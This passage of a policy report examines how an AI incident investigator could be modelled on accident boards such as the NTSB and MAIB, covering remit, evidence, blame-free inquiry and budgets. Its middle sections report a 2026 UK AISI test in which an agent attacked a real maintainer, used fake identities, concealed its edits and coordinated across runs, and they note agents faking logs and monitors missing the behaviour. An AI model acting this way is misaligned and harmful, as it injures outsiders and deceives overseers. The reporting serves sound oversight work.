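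The CSB won at every stage, but slowly. Moure-Eraso's *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (2014) dates the first subpoenas to 2010 and the trial judge's order to comply to March 2013. In July 2013 the appeals court refused Transocean's request to suspend the order, so the company was bound by it while its appeal went on. By then Transocean had resisted for nearly three years, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013), and more than three years had passed since the explosion. The appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014 and later declined to rehear the case with all its judges. BP and other companies had cooperated meanwhile, according to a further *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*, so one company's refusal was enough to cause the delay.

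The CSB's subpoena power was ordinary and strong, but its remit was the weak point. Congress had defined the remit in terms that fit a refinery or a fertiliser plant, and had not updated that definition as technology moved drilling onto floating rigs. Jones remarked that in twenty years the board had never before tried to investigate anything connected with an offshore oil spill.

An AI investigator could face a worse version of this problem if its remit covered "critical safety incidents" as California defines them. A developer could deny that an incident had involved deception or had raised the risk of catastrophe, and on that ground refuse to hand over the records that would settle the question. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the remit by observable events, as the railway rules do. They could also make companies comply first and dispute the remit afterwards. Delay would then hurt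 the company rather than the board, but the rule would also help an agency that had overstepped its authority, which was Jones's worry about the CSB.

### Bringing companies into the investigation

The NTSB gets much of its evidence without a subpoena because it makes the companies part of the investigation. Under its party system, the lead investigator can invite an organisation to take part if its people, products or operations were involved in the accident and it can supply useful technical staff. After a derailment, the parties might include the railway, the company that made a failed wheel bearing, a union and the federal rail regulator. Their specialists join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, to examine the wreckage, read the recorders and assemble the facts.

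A board with a small staff cannot employ an expert on every type of locomotive or ship's engine, so the system gives it knowledge it would otherwise lack. Companies also learn of a hazard early and can start to fix it before the report comes out. The parties often have opposing interests, which gives them a reason to check each other's accounts. For example, a railway that would like to blame a bearing works alongside the bearing's manufacturer.

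Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation may be defendants in lawsuits over the same accident. They see the evidence well before the victims' families do, and they can influence the factual record by choosing what to volunteer. The NTSB has rules meant to limit these advantages. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, participants must follow the lead investigator's directions, and only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. The parties can propose findings at the end, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them and the board's members vote on the cause.

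The NTSB enforces these rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the vehicle's data, though Tesla claimed it had already withdrawn. After the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly accused the railway, Norfolk Southern, of abusing the party process, partly by being slow to supply information. But investigators lose a company's help when they expel it, so the threat is weakest where only that company understands the system that failed. This is the case for most frontier models. Nobody outside a developer knows in detail how it trained a model, and an AI incident may not involve a second company that knows enough to contradict the developer.

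The British branches have no party system. They question companies' experts but generally give the companies no formal role until they send out the draft report for comment.

So far, AI companies have invited independent investigators in and agreed the scope with them, as OpenAI did when outside researchers examined the Hugging Face breach. Under the NTSB's party system, the investigator invites the participants and sets the terms. That difference probably matters more than how many company engineers take part.

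### A security test that reached real people

An incident at a government laboratory in July 2026 illustrates the evidence an AI investigator would need. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, tests what the most capable models can do. That month it was comparing two simulated networks that it uses for hacking tests. It asked seven models to find a protected piece of data inside one of them, and ran the exercise 122 times. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the researchers had deliberately left the agents with internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

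On the morning of 28 July a security alert showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The record showed that agents in separate runs helped each other, with one leaving public notes on how to reuse its accounts and later agents finding and using them. The maintainer refused the malicious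 code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the figure of nine in 43 runs for Mythos 5.

The records that explain such an incident are of several kinds, and each can mislead or disappear in its own way.

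- **Transcripts** hold the instructions given to the model, its written reasoning, its commands and the results. They are the nearest thing to a flight recorder. But developers sometimes supply only a summary of the reasoning, and investigators need the full text.
- **Context summaries** replace older parts of a transcript during long tasks. When the record grows too long for the model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Mythos 5's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so the misdescription carried forward into everything that followed. An investigator needs both the summary and the text it replaced.
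- **The exact model and its settings** matter because close relatives can behave very differently. In later simulated tests Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1. A developer that retires a version without keeping a copy removes the chance to test it again.
- **Monitoring records** show what the company's alarms caught. They can give false comfort: Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.
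- **Outside records** include network traffic and accounts on other companies' websites. UK AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, worked together to remove what the agent had left there. That was a sensible clean-up, but an independent investigator would want copies first.
- **Staff messages and configuration histories** show what people knew and decided. No transcript can explain why somebody left the internet connection open.

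Agents can also tamper with records, as OpenAI's did when they faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach. A log that an agent can write to is weak evidence of what the agent did. The most useful records for an investigator, such as the network alert on 28 July, therefore come from a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

### What developers have to keep

International rules specify what a large ship's recorder must store, and the ship's master must protect the data after an accident. Frontier developers have no equivalent duty under the three American state laws. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that none of these laws specifies what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. Ordinary American litigation rules do require a company to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but that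 duty may begin too late, because a company will not expect a lawsuit over an incident it has not noticed.

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to a developer's own tests of a general-purpose model.

A recent case suggests that six months would be too short anyway. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had got into outside organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while gathering material for METR, the outside research group. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from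 January, which Anthropic could not have found if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. UK AISI ran a similar but smaller search. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed.

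These searches show that keeping the records is feasible, at least for test transcripts. They also show why some of the people searching should come from outside the company. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing evidence for somebody else, and it used one of its own models to review the 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct by other versions of that model.

GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data developers must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator, which would have helped in the Hugging Face breach. Ordinary users' conversations would need different rules, because keeping them for years would create privacy problems that keeping test records mostly would not.

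### Rerunning the attack

Investigators of an AI incident who have the transcript and the model can come close to rerunning the incident with one detail changed, which chemical investigators cannot do with an explosion. UK AISI used this method to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. During the July test, the model had described its targets as simulated characters, and the institute wanted to know whether this mistake explained the attack.

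In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced the misleading words in the context summary with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet connection was real. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions. Another AI model, with no internet access, invented realistic responses to the tested model's commands, so nothing could reach a real person. The team ran each of ten models 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels of added information.

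With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still kept attacking in three of 25 runs. A mistaken belief about the maintainer cannot fully explain the attacks, since the model attacked even when its answers were correct.

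The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in the replies. In 90% of its replies, Mythos 5 pointed to a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. In 12% it cited the fact that the date was 2026. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore that the attack could continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, whether or not its reasons were sound.

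Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

A separate experiment tested how often the behaviour would arise in new settings. The team wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a record of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three other models did so in 1% to 8% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and two never did. When Mythos 5 did not try this, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. For several newer models, the reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits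 of the task.

The reruns are strong evidence that Mythos 5 would press on with an attack despite clear information, but weaker evidence about other things. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its results may not predict its behaviour on the real internet. Some newer Anthropic models often wrote that they might be taking an alignment test, which checks whether models act as their makers intend. The researchers could not tell whether these models scored better because they behaved better or only because they were better at detecting tests. Much of the analysis depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was itself being tested, both simulated the internet's responses and classified the results.

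To check the theory about training, UK AISI would have needed information on how Anthropic trained the model, which it did not have and has no legal power to demand. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts while a larger group saw redacted versions. This worked, but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. An AI investigator would need a legal right to obtain documents and to run the model with the developer's filters off and its full reasoning visible. Accident law has a precedent, since MAIB inspectors can in some circumstances have equipment dismantled and tested.

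UK AISI was also examining its own test. Its staff had chosen to allow internet access and had not told the agents to avoid real people. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly suggested to the agents that they could not solve the task within its limits. Monitoring was general and not designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute disclosed all of this within about a week and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, which is more candour than many companies show after an accident.

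The reruns leave these failings largely untested, however. They began with the attack already under way, so they measured whether the model would stop, not what had started it. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut continued attacks from all 25 runs to three, which suggests that clear instructions matter a lot. But the model received that section in a context summary after the attack had begun, and the researchers did not test whether the same instruction in the original task, or a task the agents knew they could solve, would have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues chose to cover only the model's part in the incident, and the institute dealt with security and test design in separate work. An outside investigator would probably have tested the model's behaviour and the test design together, because a finding that clearer instructions would have prevented the attack would matter to every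 laboratory that runs such tests.

Anthropic published an analysis on the same day, 23 October. Its interest is the opposite of the tester's, because a developer looks better if the test, rather than the model, was at fault. Anthropic had already concluded, in an earlier study of its own incidents, that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating real targets as simulated. That conclusion is more credible because it went against the company's interest.

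UK AISI has also given METR the transcripts for an independent review, though no law required it to. A reporting duty that binds only frontier developers would not have covered the institute, because it tests other organisations' models and does not train frontier models itself.

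## Investigating without assigning blame

The law can oblige a witness to answer an inspector, but a reluctant witness can still give the shortest answer that is true. Accident investigation boards therefore promise that they are not there to settle fault, and the law backs the promise by limiting what others may do with the evidence. The argument for this kind of blame-free investigation has three steps:

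1. People who know what went wrong will say more if nobody can use their words to punish them or make them pay.
2. Fuller accounts lead investigators to truer causes, especially the causes behind the last person's mistake.
3. Companies and regulators that know the true causes can prevent more accidents.

Any of these steps could fail. Witnesses may talk without a promise, or stay silent despite one out of loyalty or embarrassment. Wreckage and records may reveal the causes without their testimony. The people who receive the findings may do nothing. The claim about candour is especially hard to measure, because a board cannot count what witnesses kept to themselves. Two American accidents provide a rough test, because criminal investigators worked on both at the same time as the safety board.

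### What the law protects

The MAIB's rules are the most explicit. Under *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*, inspectors must keep witness statements, interview notes, draft reports and their letters to the parties for safety purposes only, unless a court orders otherwise. Anyone who discloses this material without authority commits an offence. Witnesses may bring a lawyer, whom the inspectors cannot exclude. Lawyers in a liability case cannot use the published report as evidence, and an inspector required to attend court need not give opinions, unless the court orders otherwise.

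Before a court can order the release of a witness statement, it must take the chief inspector's views into account and be satisfied that the public interest in justice outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation, to future British safety investigations and to relations with other countries. So an inspector cannot guarantee a sailor complete secrecy, but can say that a judge would have to weigh that harm before releasing the statement.

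The police can get other evidence much more easily. The chief inspector may give them equipment, photographs of the scene, and recordings such as CCTV if the police could lawfully have collected these themselves. Most of the protected material exists only because of the safety investigation, unlike physical evidence such as a broken winch. Data from the ship's voyage data recorder is an exception, since it is protected but would exist without an investigation.

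RAIB also keeps witness statements confidential unless a court orders their release. In the United States, federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions, according to NTSB's *Fire Aboard Small Passenger Vessel Conception* (2020). The CSB's founding law has a similar rule for the CSB's findings. Both rules concern lawsuits for damages, so they do not by themselves keep a report out of a criminal trial.

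None of these rules makes a fact secret. If a sailor tells an inspector in confidence that nobody was on watch, the police can still ask the sailor who was on watch, and a prosecutor can call the rest of the crew as witnesses.

### West, Texas: a safety investigation shut out

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which sold farm supplies in the small Texas town of West. About twenty minutes after the first emergency call, the ammonium nitrate fertiliser stored in wooden bins exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site.

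The CSB sent 18 investigators and technical experts within a day. But the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and the Texas State Fire Marshal's Office had taken control of the site to find out whether somebody had started the fire on purpose. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) complained in a letter to Senator Barbara Boxer a month after the explosion that the criminal investigators had at first kept its staff out altogether. They then allowed limited access on condition that the CSB interviewed no witnesses, which delayed the CSB by almost three weeks. When a plant employee arrived for the first CSB interview on 7 May, four armed agents surrounded him and took him away for more questioning. He reappeared about four hours later.

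The letter also describes damage to the evidence. The agents used cranes and bulldozers to search for whatever had started the fire. They measured the explosion crater, refused to let the CSB measure it, and then dug it up. They took away fertiliser that might have shown how the material became unstable, despite a written agreement that the CSB could take its own samples. In their view this was purely a criminal case, so there could be only one report.

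This is one agency's side of a dispute, from a letter asking a senator for help. The police also had good reason to secure the site, with so many dead and the cause of the fire unknown. The final report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) is milder. It says the crime scene limited access and delayed interviews and testing, but the investigation continued. The CSB did eventually get some measurements, as the report includes a profile of the crater from the Army Corps of Engineers. But the report lists the original location of one fertiliser sample as unknown, and it gives three possible explanations of the detonation without settling on one, perhaps partly because of the lost evidence.

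The report took 33 months, against the 12 to 18 that the CSB had planned. The board had also warned of a backlog and budget cuts, so criminal investigators cannot account for the whole delay.

Witnesses seem to have been willing to talk. In testimony to the Senate that June, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) reported that it had interviewed about 30 people and that the company was cooperating fully, even though the criminal inquiry was still open. West is therefore weak evidence that witnesses need a promise before they will speak. The investigation suffered because another agency controlled the site.

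### How an arson finding changed the lesson

In May 2016, four months after the CSB published its report, ATF announced that the fire was a crime. According to Texas Public Radio (2016), the agency had reviewed more than 400 interviews, examined the scene, run laboratory tests and ruled out all reasonable accidental and natural causes. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire standards, considers ruling out other causes a poor way to prove arson. ATF later said it had proof but would not describe it while the case was open. Ten years after the explosion, ATF (2023) was still offering a $50,000 reward for information leading to an arrest.

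Jordan Barab, then the second most senior official at the federal workplace safety regulator, told Texas Public Radio in *New Details Emerge About The Federal Fallout Of The 2013 Explosion* (2021) that the finding had done lasting harm. The EPA had tightened its chemical safety rules after the explosion, and the next administration rolled them back. Barab recalled that its main justification was that the rules had not allowed for arson. He had worked on the government's response to West, so he was not neutral, but his technical point is strong. A warehouse fire should not be able to set off an explosion that destroys part of a town, whoever lit it. The CSB had recommended fireproof bins and sprinklers, which would help against arson as much as against faulty wiring.

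One reason to keep the search for causes separate from the search for a culprit is that once people believe a criminal was responsible, the other causes can look less urgent, even when nobody has been arrested.

Good findings still have to reach people who can use them. In 2021 the station found a hardware store in Fairfield, Texas, that kept between 25 and 70 tons of ammonium nitrate in a wooden shed, 278 feet from a hospital. Less than 30 tons had exploded at West. The owner, Barry Capps, said that nobody had told him he needed sprinklers. He made plans to install them after hearing about the CSB's recommendations, which the board had published five years earlier.

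### The Conception: a prosecution alongside the safety inquiry

The Conception, a 75-foot dive boat, caught fire at anchor off southern California before dawn on 2 September 2019. All 33 passengers and one crew member, who had been sleeping below deck, died. The captain, Jerry Boylan, and four of the crew escaped.

Two days later NTSB investigators interviewed the owner and three of the surviving crew, with investigators from other federal agencies present. The crew revealed that nobody had been on patrol that night, although the boat's safety certificate required a patrol whenever passengers were in their bunks. The Coast Guard then told the NTSB that it intended to pursue criminal proceedings against Boylan.

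Boylan came in voluntarily for his interview the next morning. The federal prosecutor asked the NTSB not to go ahead, because the interview might make it harder to bring charges. He also asked it not to interview a hospitalized galley hand or anyone at the company responsible for operations. Over the following days, agents searched the company's offices and its two other boats and seized computers and thousands of pages of records. The NTSB received scans of the paper records five months later but never received the electronic evidence. Prosecutors also barred the owner from the examination of the wreckage, although he had helped design the boat and could have identified the pieces.

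The NTSB's investigation had legal priority because no agency had suggested that anybody set the fire deliberately. The prosecutor could only ask the NTSB to hold off, and the NTSB did. A rule giving a new board priority may not help much unless it also specifies who interviews the main witness and when.

The case is better evidence than West that fear makes people stop talking. News reports often wrongly described the NTSB as part of the criminal inquiry. NTSB investigators found that many people who had come forward with information were later unwilling to speak to them, or had already talked to law enforcement. The NTSB does not say how many fell into each group, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the theory predicts this behaviour when witnesses cannot tell a safety investigator from a police officer.

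It is less clear how much these obstacles harmed the investigation. The NTSB says they delayed and complicated the work without affecting its quality. There is some support for that, since the agency finished in under fourteen months and could make all ten of its new recommendations without the captain's account. They covered smoke detectors, escape routes, checks on night patrols and the company's safety management. But an agency is not the best judge of its own report, and the crew and owner had referred many of the investigators' questions to Boylan. He might have explained why the patrols had lapsed and whether the company knew.

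The NTSB could not determine what started the fire on the Conception. ATF later built a full-size copy of the boat's middle deck and concluded that the fire began in a plastic trash can, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conception boat fire that killed 34 people started in plastic trash can* (2023). The Santa Barbara Independent reports that the tests took place in 2021, so ATF was not withholding the answer while the NTSB was writing its report. But ATF's report was confidential, and the public learned of the finding from a newspaper on the fourth anniversary of the fire. The criminal investigators had better laboratory evidence than the NTSB but no duty to share it with other boat owners.

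Fuller testimony was less important to this investigation than the theory suggests, because the causes most worth fixing were visible in the boat's design and the company's habits. Both exits from the bunkroom led into the same burning room, and the rules allowed this layout. The NTSB named the company's poor oversight as the probable cause and the lack of a Coast Guard rule requiring smoke detectors in all living areas as a contributing factor. It also found that the Coast Guard had no effective way to check for night patrols, because its inspectors did not go on overnight trips. The Coast Guard wanted the captain, Boylan, prosecuted, and the trial concentrated on him, although the Coast Guard's own rules had helped make the fire so deadly.

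### Does anyone answer for the deaths?

Bereaved families and their lawyers can object that if a board finds out who was responsible but the courts may not use its findings, those people may not be held accountable. A commenter on Monforton's *ATF obstructs safety investigators examining blast at West Fertilizer* (2013), a blog post that took the CSB's side, wrote that the board should not become a "get out of jail free card". The commenter doubted that recommendations would prevent the next explosion, but thought that a reasonable certainty of prosecution for wilful negligence might.

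The usual answer is that the courts can still hold people responsible, and the Conception case supports this. The government called the surviving crew and its own experts, and the jury convicted Boylan of seaman's manslaughter after a ten-day trial. The NTSB's conclusions were not part of the trial record. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release (Dazio and Taxin, 2024, *Scuba boat captain given four year prison sentence*). His appeal failed in March 2026, and the court refused to rehear it in April, when the Miami Herald reported that he was still free but could soon go to prison.

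The appeal ruling also gives other American captains more reason to stay silent. The trial judge had required proof of gross negligence, which the prosecution defined as reckless disregard for human life. In *USA v. Boylan* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence is enough for this offence, which dates from an 1838 law on steamboats and carries up to ten years in prison. The court reasoned that passengers at sea depend entirely on the captain. But under this standard, a captain who tells an inspector that he forgot to post a night patrol may be admitting to a crime. A rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not reduce that risk.

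The right to sue is also of limited use when no defendant can pay. The fertiliser company in West, Texas, had $1 million of insurance against insured losses of about $230 million, and it filed for bankruptcy. Letting lawyers quote the CSB's report in court would not have produced the money. The rule against quoting reports in court matters more to a family suing a large company, because the family must pay its own experts to prove again what the board has already established. The family can still use the published report to learn which questions to ask.

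Not all families put punishment first. Dustin Matus, whose father died at West after going to help with the fire, was furious in 2021 that fertiliser stores still did not have to install sprinklers.

### Which protections make sense for AI

Fear of prison is probably a smaller obstacle in AI than it is at sea. Seaman's manslaughter applies only to ships, and an engineer who misconfigures a test is unlikely to face charges unless somebody is badly hurt. Companies worry more about lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. If OpenAI did withhold details of incidents from California's attorney general, as he alleges, that is the caution one would expect from a company that thinks each detail could be used as evidence against it.

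The evidence is also different, because transcripts and network logs record the same commands whether or not anyone is promised confidentiality. A company that fears lawsuits might keep fewer logs, but a legal duty to preserve them is the better remedy. Shielding transcripts from courts would deprive victims of the best evidence of what happened and help the investigator little.

Interviews with staff deserve the protection that the MAIB gives them. They would be far fewer than logs, but they may be the only way to learn why someone ignored a warning. A company's frank internal review after an incident deserves the same protection if the company writes it for the investigator. Courts could still question the same employees and obtain the original records, as they can after a shipping accident.

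The rule that keeps a board's report out of liability cases is also worth copying, mainly because it lets investigators write about likely causes without having to defend every sentence in court. It would do little for a developer whose logs already prove what its model did. Copying the American wording would leave a gap, however, because a ban limited to damages suits might not cover a state that sued for penalties, and state attorneys general have been among the first to act against AI developers.

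Criminal inquiries are likely too, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers has done something that would be a crime if a person did it. At West there was only one blast site to examine, but a board and a prosecutor can each have a complete copy of a transcript. The law could require whichever agency gets the records first to give the other a copy within days. The British marine rules do not count a deliberate act intended to cause harm as an accident, and a company might argue that its agent's attack was deliberate. An AI law should make clear that only a person's intent counts.

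#### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that candid, early reporting will not be used against the reporter in stated ways. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, and the case for them is strongest for near misses. As an outside victim, Hugging Face could raise the alarm itself. But when a model does something alarming inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it, and the public depends on the company's willingness to disclose it.

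An earlier proposal shows how hard it is to make the promise convincing. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a voluntary national reporting hub for AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes standards but does not enforce rules. The hub was modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral party on behalf of the aviation regulator. Reporters could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff, and the forms would require as little as possible. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. But staff might also pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court, with "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily. A cautious company lawyer would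 want to know what those steps were before advising anyone to report.

A narrower promise would be easier to believe. The government could agree not to use a company's promptly filed incident report as evidence for penalties against that company, while remaining free to prove its case with other evidence. The promise should not cover companies that hid an incident or destroyed records, and it should not stop victims from suing. The public would lose little, because without the promise the government might never have received the report.

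Even when an investigation assigns no blame, its findings can damage a company's reputation. Keeping them confidential would protect the company, but other developers could not learn from the incident. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch addresses this by publishing a digest twice a year of short accident accounts with the identifying details removed. That works in an industry with thousands of ships, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers would often guess which company was involved. A digest of AI incidents would therefore have to leave out more detail or wait longer before publishing.

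Some companies already report without any promise, as Anthropic and Meta did after the Hugging Face breach. But these disclosures came at a time of intense public attention, and they cannot show what companies would do in a quieter year or how many incidents went unreported. A pilot therefore makes more sense than a permanent scheme, because it would let a government compare the number and seriousness of reports before and after.

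#### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection covers employees who report their own company's failings. It doesn't shield the company itself, so the public gives up the least by granting it, compared with these other protections. An employee of an AI company usually has more to fear from the employer than from a prosecutor. Croxton and colleagues pointed to reports that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking out. They wanted to ban companies from preventing or punishing disclosures to the government, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. SB 53 protects some employees who work on safety at frontier developers, but a board that relied on staff interviews would need protection for everyone it might interview, including contractors and the engineers who run the servers.

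Whistleblowers would also help to stop companies from abusing a safe harbour. Without them, a company could secure the promise by sending in an early, brief and flattering report that left out the worst of what its staff knew. If the promise lapsed whenever a company had knowingly submitted an incomplete report, the company would have to consider that any engineer who had seen the logs could tell the board what was missing.

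## Money, staff and protection from political control

Legal protection does little for a witness if the board has too few inspectors to take a statement, or if the government closes it before the report comes out. Accident investigation boards are small and cheap compared with the industries they examine, which makes them easy to put under pressure. The CSB has spent much of the past decade under threat of closure, and the US board that most resembled an AI investigator lost all its members in a day.

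### What a report costs

The table divides each board's spending by the number of investigation reports it published. The figures come from the CSB's accounts, the RAIB's review of 2025, the MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The NTSB's report count, given earlier, is for 2025.

| Board | Annual spending | Staff | Reports published | Spending per report |
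|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSB | $14.1 million (year to September 2025) | 42 | 22 in three years | $1.9 million |
| RAIB | £6.1 million (2024–25 budget) | not given | 10 in 2025 | £0.61 million |
| MAIB | £4.5 million (2024–25) | about 32 | 20 in 2024 | £0.22 million |
| NTSB | $143.8 million (year to September 2025) | 421 | 1,436 in 2025 | $0.10 million |

The MAIB's staff number is an estimate. MAIB (2023) counted 37.2 full-time posts, and the branch has since lost about 15% of its staff.

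The NTSB's average is low because all but 79 of its reports concerned aviation, and most of the aviation reports were probably short. Its rail and marine offices make a fairer comparison. In fiscal 2025 the marine office spent $6.9 million and had 22 full-time posts. The office for railways, pipelines and hazardous materials spent $15.2 million and had 45. Neither amount includes the shared costs of the laboratory, lawyers, computer systems and five board members. If each investigating office bears these costs in proportion to its own spending, the marine work costs about $13 million a year and the rail, pipeline and hazardous materials work about $29 million. On that basis the NTSB's marine work costs more than twice as much as the whole MAIB.

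Cost per report in a single year is a poor measure of efficiency. RAIB published few reports in 2025 because it had started few investigations in 2024. Its breakdown of cases by type adds up to 66 full investigations between 2021 and 2025, or about 13 a year, which would put the cost of each at about £0.46 million. The MAIB published ten reports in 2023 and twenty in 2024 with about the same money, so its cost per report roughly halved. The CSB published only four final reports in fiscal 2025, at $3.5 million each. Its three-year average is lower, at $1.9 million, because it was clearing a backlog of cases, some dating from 2016, that earlier budgets had partly paid for. The true cost of a CSB report is therefore probably higher than that average.

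The American boards also pay more. Salaries and benefits at the NTSB come to about $235,000 per full-time post, compared with about £97,000 in the MAIB's 2023 plan. Pay cannot explain the whole difference, because the CSB also uses more people. It has nearly six employees for each report it publishes in a year, while the MAIB has between two and three. This may be because a refinery explosion takes longer to understand than the loss of a small fishing boat.

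### What the figures leave out

Other organisations pay for some of the accident boards' work. When a manufacturer's engineers join an NTSB investigation under the party system, their employer pays them. In Britain the rail regulator, not RAIB, asks most companies how they have responded to RAIB's recommendations. The NTSB follows up its own recommendations, and its office for recommendations and communications has more staff than its marine office. The CSB relies on other federal agencies for accounting, travel and personnel services.

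Boards also do a lot of work that never becomes a full report. RAIB's £6.1 million paid for preliminary examinations, safety digests and an urgent warning as well as full reports. A board that stopped this work would lower its cost per report only if it also cut its budget, and railways would lose the warnings.

A single investigation can push a small agency over budget. According to MAIB figures for 2009 to 2021, the branch overspent in 2016 after raising the Louisa, a fishing boat that had sunk off the Outer Hebrides with the loss of three of her four crew. The government's sale of the boat contributed to an underspend the next year. The CSB has a separate emergency fund for such costs, with a balance of $844,145 in September 2025. An AI investigator could face the same problem, because one case might need far more computing than the rest of the year's work together.

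None of these figures measures accidents prevented. The CSB's 22 reports covered accidents that caused more than $3 billion in damage, and the board spent about $41 million over the same period. The board paid for itself if its work prevented even one large explosion, but nobody can identify an explosion it prevented.

### Staff and pay for an AI investigator

No government has run a body of this kind, so any estimate depends on assumptions. This one assumes an American board that receives about 500 incident reports a year, roughly as many as RAIB, and completes six full investigations.

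| Group | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three investigation teams | 12 | Four people in a team, each team finishing two cases a year |
| Technical laboratory | 8 | Reruns models, analyses logs and keeps evidence secure |
| Incident desk | 4 | Reads reports and makes preliminary inquiries |
| Lawyers | 4 | Demands for evidence, and disputes over remit and confidentiality |
| Recommendations and publishing | 5 | Writes reports and follows up the replies |
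| Management, security and administration | 7 | |
| **Total** | **40** | |

The team size comes from the MAIB, which had four teams in May 2026, each with a principal inspector and three inspectors. Two cases a year per team is a guess, and an optimistic one if developers resist requests for evidence. The MAIB's 20 reports in 2024 work out at about five per team, but its inspectors have more than thirty years of earlier cases to draw on. UK AISI took almost three months to publish its analysis of Mythos 5's part in the July incident alone.

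Forty people at the NTSB's average of $235,000 a post would cost $9.4 million a year. The NTSB spends about 35 cents on rent, travel, equipment and contractors for each dollar of pay, which would add $3.3 million. A further $3 million for computing brings the total to roughly $16 million, or $2.6 million per report. The computing allowance is the least certain figure. Lawmakers could reduce it by requiring developers to provide the model under investigation and the machine time to run it.

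Hiring is the harder problem. The 20 investigators and laboratory staff would need to understand how developers train and test frontier models, and those developers are the other main employers of people who do. Raising the average cost of these posts to $400,000 would take the total to $19 million and the cost per report to $3.2 million. Even $400,000 is probably well below what a frontier developer offers an experienced engineer. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, so Congress would have to exempt the body from the usual pay scale, as it has done for some financial regulators. A British version on MAIB pay would cost about £5 million, excluding computing, and hiring would be even harder.

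Both American totals fall within the $10 million to $25 million a year that Croxton and colleagues estimated in 2024 for a reporting hub that would not carry out investigations. An extra team of four would add $0.9 million to $1.6 million in pay. Funding on this scale is unlikely to be the main obstacle.
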